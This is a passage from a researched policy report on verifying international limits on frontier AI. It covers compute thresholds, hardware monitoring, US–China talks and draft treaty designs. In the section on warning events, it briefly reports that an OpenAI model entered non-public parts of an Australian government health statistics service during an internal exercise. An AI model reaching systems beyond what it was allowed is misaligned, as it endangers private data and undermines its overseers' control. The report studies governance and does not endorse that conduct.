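Harack and colleagues (July 2025) are more optimistic that engineers can separate the two kinds of information. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty covers even that work. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not with what existed in 2025. They are much less hopeful about verification for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

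The scheme depends on a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. An operator first commits to its records with hashes, as in the sampling method, then sends the encrypted records to the centre. The centre checks them against the rules using software that both sides have examined, and releases only the result. The hashes could come from security features already present in leading chips or from separate devices in the network, and using both would give two independent checks.

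Harack and colleagues put much of their hope in devices outside the AI chip. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take years and require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each government would suspect a hidden function. A network device can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture together or test. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to develop and install. This fits Vaynman's point that familiar and even outdated technology helps both sides know what a monitor can collect.

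Ansari is more pessimistic, concluding that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. Much of the disagreement arises because they consider different methods. Ansari's examples are cryptographic proof of training, and counters and off-switches inside chips, while Harack and colleagues rely more on equipment around the chips. Both agree that physical inspections need no new technology.

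The optimistic case still rests on designs and estimates. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet worked out how to build a neutral data centre and keep its contents safe from everyone, including the governments that run it. Their scheme also requires both sides to inspect all the relevant hardware and keep monitoring it. The software could hide a laboratory's data from a foreign government, but the foreign technicians who installed the devices would still see the building, so managed access would have to protect whatever they could see there.

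Even the best evidence this equipment provides about a declared cluster cannot rule out an undeclared one elsewhere. The filtering scheme therefore depends on the search for chips, which gets harder as clusters get smaller.

### Why a compute threshold ages

A threshold counts operations because powerful models have usually been trained with large amounts of computation. That relationship changes as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

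The news mattered because several rules and proposals had used 10²⁶ as the threshold for a very large run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements based on verifying compute, and noted that the figure also included the later stages of training. Another forum member replied that "most" does not mean "all", so Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed several leading models.

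Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when California wrote its AI safety law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He thinks the lower figure may affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten found that absolute limits on training in draft international agreements ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

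Lowering the number buys less time than it seems to. Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold every year. After t years, a developer can then match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations.

After two years, that is 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about fifteen months of progress. The last column below assumes chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and a 100-day training run.

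| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

At the start, the training run needs a cluster that satellites can probably find, but two years later it fits in a building with only as much cooling as a supermarket. If governments kept the threshold where it was, it would stop covering the abilities they were worried about, but if they lowered it, inspectors would have to look for clusters too small to recognise from outside.

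The example probably exaggerates the speed of the change. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If developers measure their sixfold gain on large runs, smaller runs would gain less, and matching today's model in two years would take more than 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Better chips would have the opposite effect, since fewer of them could do the same work.

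Training is also no longer the only way to make a model more capable. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can get better results by using more compute for inference. Suppose a short answer takes 10¹⁴ operations and a model uses a thousand times as many on a difficult problem. The total is 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. A rule about training would not cover this, however much the extra work improved the answer. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training that uses much less compute than the original run.

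For these reasons, Daley defends the threshold only as a temporary warning sign. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, and it produces evidence before the model is ready. He expects a treaty would have to change what it measures as the technology changes.

Other measures have weaknesses too. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this score doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

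*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes checking how a company divides its computing between serving customers and developing more capable models. Companies would log each job, sort the jobs using software and human judgement, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. This would cover many small experiments that a threshold for single runs would miss. Dean and Larsen admit that a company trying hard could evade their basic method, but they think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport how it uses 60,000 of them. At the speed assumed in the table, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

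## Whether the political conditions for an AI body exist

By early December 2026 no government had agreed to let an international body inspect its AI chips, training runs or models. The United States and China had begun a dialogue about AI risks, the United Nations had a scientific panel, and several groups of states and companies had signed declarations. Before any of these could become a verification body, governments would have to want limits on AI, agree on who accepts them first and decide what happens to a violator. Better monitoring equipment would not be enough. Private companies also own most of what inspectors would need to see.

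### What governments have agreed so far

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the first, held in Beijing in May, with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) and expected later meetings to limit risks without settling the main conflicts.

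On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of those talks. Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington four days later. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Neither government has said publicly who will staff the alert channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain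 Unclear*, 2026).

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's wish to keep AI under human control but no military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Outsiders could hardly check it, since a missile launched on an officer's order looks the same as one launched by a program. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement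 on AI safety, but the Chinese account mentions no such agreement, so the report is best treated as unconfirmed.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research once a year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

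At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

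Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| Initiative | What it provides | Verification |
|---|---|---|
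| US–China dialogue and alert channel, September 2026 | Exchange of views; warnings about serious incidents | None |
| Shenzhen pledge, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations, by the American account | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Yearly summary of research; yearly meeting | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared alerts; outside testing "where appropriate" | Some testing, with no body that can require it |
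| Guterres's call in Barbados, November 2026 | A request for a framework within a year | Proposed, not created |

Of the items on this list, outside testing under the Paris Call comes closest to verification, because testers could check some of what a company says about its own model. But the Call sets no common limits on risk, so testers would have no agreed standard for judging the model.

### A shared gain or a prize for winning

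American officials mostly describe AI as a contest. In June Bessent said in a speech that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Even while praising the Shenzhen pledge, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Xi, by contrast, has asked for safeguards, in Shenzhen and two months earlier in Washington, where Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*).

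The two men may see the danger differently, but their positions in the race could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a government thinks it will win with probability q and that the race will end in a disaster for everyone with probability d. Winning is worth W, losing costs L, disaster costs D, and an agreement to hold back is worth zero. The government prefers to race as long as

(1 − d)[qW − (1 − q)L] − dD > 0

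The table uses invented values, with W and L both 10 and D 100.

| Government's estimate of its chance of winning | Racing looks better if the risk of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 3.8% |
| 55% | 1.0% |
| 30% | No level; restraint always looks better |

A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning the race and a follower with a 30 per cent chance could agree that the danger is, say, 2 per cent, but only the follower would want an agreement. If both governments think they have a 70 per cent chance, neither wants one. That is roughly what happened in 1946, when Washington expected a long monopoly and Moscow expected to break it. The calculation is crude because it treats restraint as equally valuable to both sides, whereas a leader might value an agreement that froze its lead.

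Xi's appeals are also weak evidence that China would accept limits. He has given up nothing to make them so far, and he has not publicly offered to admit inspectors. A country that is behind in AI gains from any rule that slows the leading country, whether or not it plans to comply.

The two governments do seem to share a narrower interest in preventing a malfunctioning model from starting a war, and the alert channel makes sense for both even if each is determined to win. AI would therefore score "partly" for gain on the scale used for the thirteen earlier cases. A body that investigated accidents would score a clear "yes", and one that capped training runs would probably score "no".

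### Who would have to move first

Washington has tightened its chip controls during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from using American-designed chips in data centres abroad. Trump then told the leaders there that "we won't allow" regulation that would control or stifle AI, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

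Most verification schemes begin with an inventory of chips, which would be awkward for China. A full list would show American officials which smuggling routes and foreign data centres China had used to get around the export controls, and the United States could close them off before giving anything in return. If China understated its holdings to protect those routes, it would be violating the agreement from the start.

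China would presumably want the controls relaxed first. But the United States can't take chips back once it has sold them, so if China then refused inspectors, the Americans would have helped a rival catch up. Each side would be giving up something it could not recover for something the other could withhold, as in the Baruch Plan.

Smaller steps would reduce the risk. The two governments could start by declaring only the largest data centres, which satellites can find anyway, and the United States could license a limited number of chips in return. Nobody has publicly proposed such an exchange, and the negotiators have avoided the subject. Keeping export controls out of the September talks made it easier to agree on an alert channel, but it removed the concession China is most likely to want.

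Which country concedes first would matter less if both gave something up at the same time, for example by each pausing a large training run. Even then, the country with more chips could resume faster.

### Who could stop it

Either the United States or China can end the dialogue between them. They could not stop other governments from founding a verification body, because the UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. But that body's inspectors would have no right to enter American or Chinese data centres, so it would leave out the two countries where inspection matters most.

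Reports differ on a word that affects how much regulation Trump opposes. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, quotes him as opposing any "robust" regulation. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist" regulation instead. Opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for strict national rules, which a treaty could later connect, but opposing any "robust" regulation would not. An international inspectorate looks unacceptable under either wording.

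A future president might think differently but would still need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the nuclear test ban treaty fell short of that in 1999. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it. Congress could also write export controls into law, and negotiators could then no longer offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. Business Standard reports that a spying scandal around Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, has emboldened members who want stricter controls. China's legislature is not an independent obstacle like Congress. The party leadership and armed forces could refuse an agreement, but outsiders know much less about their views.

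Chip makers have no formal veto, but they could delay a system that relied on registries or on-chip security features, because only they know their designs and production records well. Governments have considerable power over them, as the new export rule shows, so the companies' resistance would probably change the system's design and timetable more than the outcome.

### Punishing a country that can refuse

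The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so a treaty that relied on the Council could not punish either of them. Baruch tried to remove the veto for atomic violations, but the Soviet Union refused. No public evidence suggests that Washington or Beijing would be more willing to give up the veto now.

The penalty both sides could most easily accept is the end of the agreement. If one side cheats, the other resumes whatever it had stopped. This needs no court or vote, but it deters cheating only if the agreement is worth keeping. Under the formula used for secret nuclear tests, deterrence requires a detection chance of at least g/(g + L), where g is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. If L is only the value of the agreement and a secret lead is worth ten times as much, inspectors need a 91 per cent chance of catching the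 violation. If the two are equal, 50 per cent is enough. Officials who say that nothing else would matter after losing the race imply that g is enormous.

Cutting off chips would be a stronger penalty, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between equals. Today the United States could use it against China and would have little to fear from it. The penalty may also not work for long. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

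### Companies that own the technology

When Baruch spoke in 1946, the American government owned the country's bomb factories and could have offered to open them to inspectors or close them. Today private companies own most of the leading AI chips and models. A government that promised inspections would have to compel or persuade those companies to admit inspectors.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their proposal does not include an inspectorate. Anthropic's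 Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, despite his doubts about measuring models by how well they predict text.

There is a good case for starting with companies, because they hold the training records, employ the people who understand them, and could begin without waiting for a treaty. A few laboratories build the most capable American models, so a small group could cover much of frontier AI development. If these companies worked out tests and record-keeping together, governments could adopt the results, as negotiators of the chemical weapons ban adopted advice from chemical firms.

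The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September several executives signed an agreement with Trump that consisted mainly of self-regulation.

Opponents of a cap have serious arguments too. A company that holds back loses customers and staff to one that doesn't, and an American agreement might mainly benefit Chinese laboratories. Limits agreed among today's leaders could also protect them from newcomers, and American antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between competitors unless the government approved it. Delay would also do harm if more capable models would have produced new medicines sooner.

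The chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent, but the convention protected the industry's exports and left most of its products unrestricted. An AI company would have to accept limits on its main product. It also has a stronger reason to want its rivals inspected than to be inspected first.

This makes the support of private firms a separate political condition, since a body could fail if companies refused to cooperate even though their government was willing. But company support can't replace government support. OpenAI has no authority to open a Chinese data centre to inspectors, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when its owners or prospects change.

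### Technical exchange, pressure or a warning event

People who accept that the conditions are poor still disagree about what to do next. Some want the talks to remain a technical exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, nonsensitive information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They could do so without agreeing on who is ahead or who must stop. The international group of seismologists created in 1976 benefited from a similar arrangement, because governments could take part without committing to negotiate.

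But nearly twenty years passed before test ban negotiators could use that group's work, and the nuclear powers went on testing in the meantime. AI developers may build several generations of models in the time experts take to agree on definitions. Test methods can also be harmful, since developers can use a good test for a dangerous ability to measure their progress towards it. A modest exchange could still settle the urgent matter of how to handle incidents. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two governments have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common idea of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

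The advocates of pressure start from distrust of China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. If that is true, an unverified promise of restraint would offer little assurance, while chip controls at least slow a rival without its consent. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme shows the risk of trusting a treaty without inspectors. Pressure can also precede an agreement. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to inspections and gave up its own, although the change of leaders in Moscow probably mattered at least as much.

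If this pressure works, it may make China readier to negotiate but the United States less interested. As the earlier table shows, a leader that becomes more confident of winning will tolerate a greater risk of disaster before it wants an agreement. The pressure also encourages China to build the chips that would end American leverage.

Others expect little until something goes wrong. Governments strengthened the IAEA after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme, and a serious AI incident might have a similar effect. Small incidents have already crossed borders. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Guterres wants countries to share information about such incidents and near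 misses, which could help them judge the danger before a disaster. In the calculation above, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning would switch from racing to restraint if its estimate of the risk rose from 2 to 4 per cent.

But an incident can also make the race seem more worth winning. A model that breaks into a protected network is alarming, but it also shows what such a model could do to an enemy. If the incident doubled both the value the leader placed on winning and the harm it attached to losing, the leader would keep racing until the risk reached about 7 per cent. The bombing of Hiroshima was a far clearer warning than any AI incident so far, and it led Stalin to speed up his own atomic programme.

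A warning would also be more useful if a body already existed to act on it. In 1991 the IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and a legal mandate, but its members still took six years to approve the Additional Protocol. Governments alarmed by an AI incident in 2027 would have no comparable body to strengthen and would first have to create one.

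## Designs meant to avoid the earlier failures

No organisation can yet inspect AI chips or training runs, but several groups have drafted designs for one that could. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that many technical measures recur. The designs differ more in who would govern the body, who could order an inspection and who could stop one.

### Who would decide

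The most detailed draft, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. They could reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, in six months.

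A council would govern the agreement, at first with only two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. This would protect both governments from being outvoted by a hostile majority, which the Soviet Union feared in 1946. But a challenge inspection also needs the council's consent, so each government could block an inspection on its own soil or a finding that it had broken the rules.

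One article of the draft would let any party with credible evidence of a violation bypass the council and act alone. That party would normally start with sanctions but could go as far as sabotage or military strikes on data centres, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe when one nuclear power makes it against another.

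The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. UNSCOM lost Iraq's cooperation partly because its findings could reach Saddam's enemies, and this draft would require such sharing. Monitored runs would have fewer secrets to expose than today's laboratories do, because they could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information as a risk.

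*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training but handles both problems differently. A majority of its fifteen-seat council can order an inspection, so neither great power could block one alone. Its agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. The lack of a veto makes the body stronger on paper but gives both powers a reason not to join.

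*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work. However, an institute may be able to examine the inner workings only of models made in its own country, and the other institutes would then have to accept its results. Allies might accept them, but between rivals this would be close to each state verifying itself.

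Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. A permanent network would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when the data looked wrong or a member asked, and would visit the largest sites routinely.

Others, including Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model. Wasil describes an "IAEA for AI" that would set safety standards, conduct inspections and coordinate help in emergencies. Some versions would also track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium, or look for forbidden projects outside a joint international laboratory. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

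| Design | Members | Main powers | What triggers an inspection | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All states may join; the United States and China form the first council | Ban or approve training runs; track chips | Credible information or a member's request | The council, by consensus | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include the United States and China | Test models above a threshold | Routine visits or a challenge | Safety institutes judge the risk | The state pauses the model's development |
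| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Many states | Monitor computing; inspect | Anomaly, request or routine | Left open | Left open |
| "IAEA for AI" | Many states | Set standards; inspect; coordinate emergencies | Routine visits or suspicion | A board, if it copies the IAEA | Report to the Security Council |

Laboratory heads have proposed a narrower body, led by the United States. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the plans of Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei agree on this and on independent testing. Such a body might open sooner than a global one, but it would give China little assurance about American laboratories and would have no right to enter Chinese ones.

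### Starting with two states

The test ban treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44 states it names. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, two states would both ratify about 90 per cent of the time, while all 44 would do so about 10 per cent of the time. Starting with two states would also postpone an argument about the United Nations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that American and Chinese policy statements disagree about the UN's role in setting and overseeing rules. Experts from the two countries already share some vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, which have produced three reports on AI terminology.

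The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal of this kind, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so, so there would be no global regulator.

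A body that starts with only the United States and China leaves every other country free to continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues expect that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would take a couple of years to reach the level at which the two countries had stopped. A two-member body also has no other members to keep it running when the two quarrel about something else. For example, the United States and Russia did not resume New START inspections after the Covid-19 pandemic because of their dispute over Ukraine.

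### Working before the treaty does

The Group of Scientific Experts tested seismic equipment on the understanding that taking part did not commit any government to negotiate. AI engineers could work on the same terms, using old chips and made-up workloads. One team would hide a forbidden training run among permitted ones, and another would try to find it. This would show how well the detection methods work against people trying to cheat, which trials with cooperative operators cannot show.

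The exercise would also teach both teams how to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. Keeping the results secret would help only against third parties, but the most likely evaders are the two governments taking part.

A technical body could start work before its treaty takes effect, as the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty did. It could keep a registry of new chips, search satellite images for large data centres and collect incident reports without needing the right to enter any site. But governments that already receive this information may feel less need to ratify the treaty.

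Hiring inspectors would be difficult at any stage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost roughly as much as the OPCW's annual budget.

### Warnings instead of limits

A government that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a cap on training, but it may still want to know what its rival is doing. Daley's agreement relies on this, since it bans only undeclared training runs. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes the related argument that the openness in Plan A could let people learn which developments are frightening and stop those.

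A warning restricts nobody, so it is easier to accept than a cap but achieves less. It may even speed up the race if a government hears about a rival's huge training run and starts its own in response. And if the two sides haven't agreed on what would count as alarming, each notice could start an argument.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

No member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because accusing another member has political consequences. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting the monitoring network trigger one. If a site declared that it only served customers but its power use resembled that of a long training run, inspectors would visit without one government having to accuse another.

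Software that triggers inspections would sometimes raise false alarms. If it checked 1,000 large data centres every week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would cause 52 needless inspections a year, more than the 40 that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow in the United States and China combined. A cheat could also set off false alarms on purpose to use up the quota, or learn the trigger threshold and stay below it.

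With only two members, a simpler fix is possible: either government could have the right to make challenge inspections without a council vote. The same draft already limits each country to 20 a year, which would prevent most harassment, so requiring the council's consent adds little except a way to refuse inspections. A government would still have to make an accusation to get an inspection.

### A threshold that can move

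A fixed compute threshold weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise it. Other proposals they review include a yearly meeting of states or changes every couple of months. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it.

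A consensus rule's most important feature is its default when members disagree. In that draft the old threshold returns, so the agreement loosens by default as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, but that ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. If the threshold instead fell every year unless both governments voted to keep it, whoever wanted a looser limit would have to secure the agreement. But a legislature might refuse to ratify limits that tighten automatically, especially if it could not tell which companies they would affect in five years.

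Governments will also want to know how the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that named the conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a fixed term. When it ended, an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Companies that expected the term to run out could spend it preparing to race afterwards.

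Finke suggests that a state wanting to leave the agreement early should give four months' notice, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would give up or disable its large clusters. Their version protects the remaining states better, but a government would be much slower to sign it.

### One exchange, step by step

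Starting with warnings would work best as part of an exchange in which each step prepares for the next. The exchange below is only an illustration and assumes the two governments have already tested the equipment together.

| Step | What each side reveals or gives | What it loses if the other stops | When the next step becomes acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Both list data centres above 10 megawatts and their total computing power. The United States also licenses a small batch of chips. | China has revealed its computing power at sites satellites could mostly find. The United States has sold chips. | Neither side has found an undeclared large site for six months. |
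| 2. Notice | Both announce large training runs in advance. | The rival knows when its laboratories are busy. | The notices fit what satellites and power readings show. |
| 3. Sampling | Both admit network devices and repeat randomly chosen jobs. The United States licenses more chips. | Foreign technicians have seen its buildings, and the United States has sold more chips. | Thousands of checks match, and neither side's own experts can extract secrets from the results. |
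| 4. Limits | Both stop runs above a threshold. | It has lost months of progress. | The limits continue only after regular review. |

Each step can be designed to reduce the risk. In the first step, China would report its total computing power without listing types of chip, which would reveal less about how it got around export controls. In the second, each government could deposit a hash of its notice before either opened the other's notice, so that neither could write its notice after reading the other's.

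Chip sales are the hardest part of the deal to undo. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would set up new computing capacity so that it could be destroyed if the deal collapsed. A rival could hold a switch that disables the chips, or each country could build its data centres in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The United States would then risk less by selling chips, but China would depend on machines that Washington could turn off.

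By the rule used for the Baruch Plan, a government should take the next step only if it thinks the probability that the other means to finish is at least C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a completed exchange and C is the loss if the other stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that G is 4 and that each side initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the other is sincere. Suppose also that an insincere government would carry out the first step with probability 0.9, the second with 0.7 and the third with 0.4.

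| Step | Loss if the other stops | Confidence needed | Confidence before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | 0.5 | 11% | 50% |
| 2. Notice | 2 | 33% | 53% |
| 3. Sampling | 4 | 50% | 61% |
| 4. Limits | 12 | 75% | 80% |

At the outset, each government is only 50 per cent confident that the other is sincere, and neither would agree to limits. Both would agree after completing three steps. Most of the increase in confidence comes from the third step, sampling. Declaring a visible building proves little, because a government that planned to cheat would do it too. If sampling were so weak that an insincere government would accept it nine times in ten, confidence would reach only 64 per cent and the exchange would stop before the governments agreed to limits. At least one step therefore has to be hard for a cheating government to accept, and a series of small gestures isn't enough.

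The limits become harder to sustain the longer they last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years, the rival would have sixteen times as many chips as at the start and would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to respond to a secret advance, so deterring one would take more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth from month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

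Plan A's pause would last five years. Gan's figures come from a scenario and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but the model may make the agreement look better than it is in one respect, because it includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets exposed. Limiting the number of chips, as well as their use, would presumably give the agreement more time.

Supporters of Plan A reply that about 99 per cent of AI computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. During a pause, though, the open projects would not be advancing, so a covert project could gain on them. The remaining one per cent of the world's 20 million leading chips is about 200,000, and by the earlier calculation 29,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

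### Whether a weak body is worse than none

If the two governments took only the first two steps, they would have an organisation with a register of large data centres and a list of announced training runs, but no right to enter a building. A critic could say this is worse than nothing, because officials would relax and opponents of real inspection could cite the organisation as sufficient whenever someone asked for more.

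There is good evidence that this can happen, including the powerless UN forum on forests and the IAEA's regular inspections of Iraq before 1991. The annotated treaty draft also advises against taking smaller steps first, but for a different reason. It describes the situation as already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

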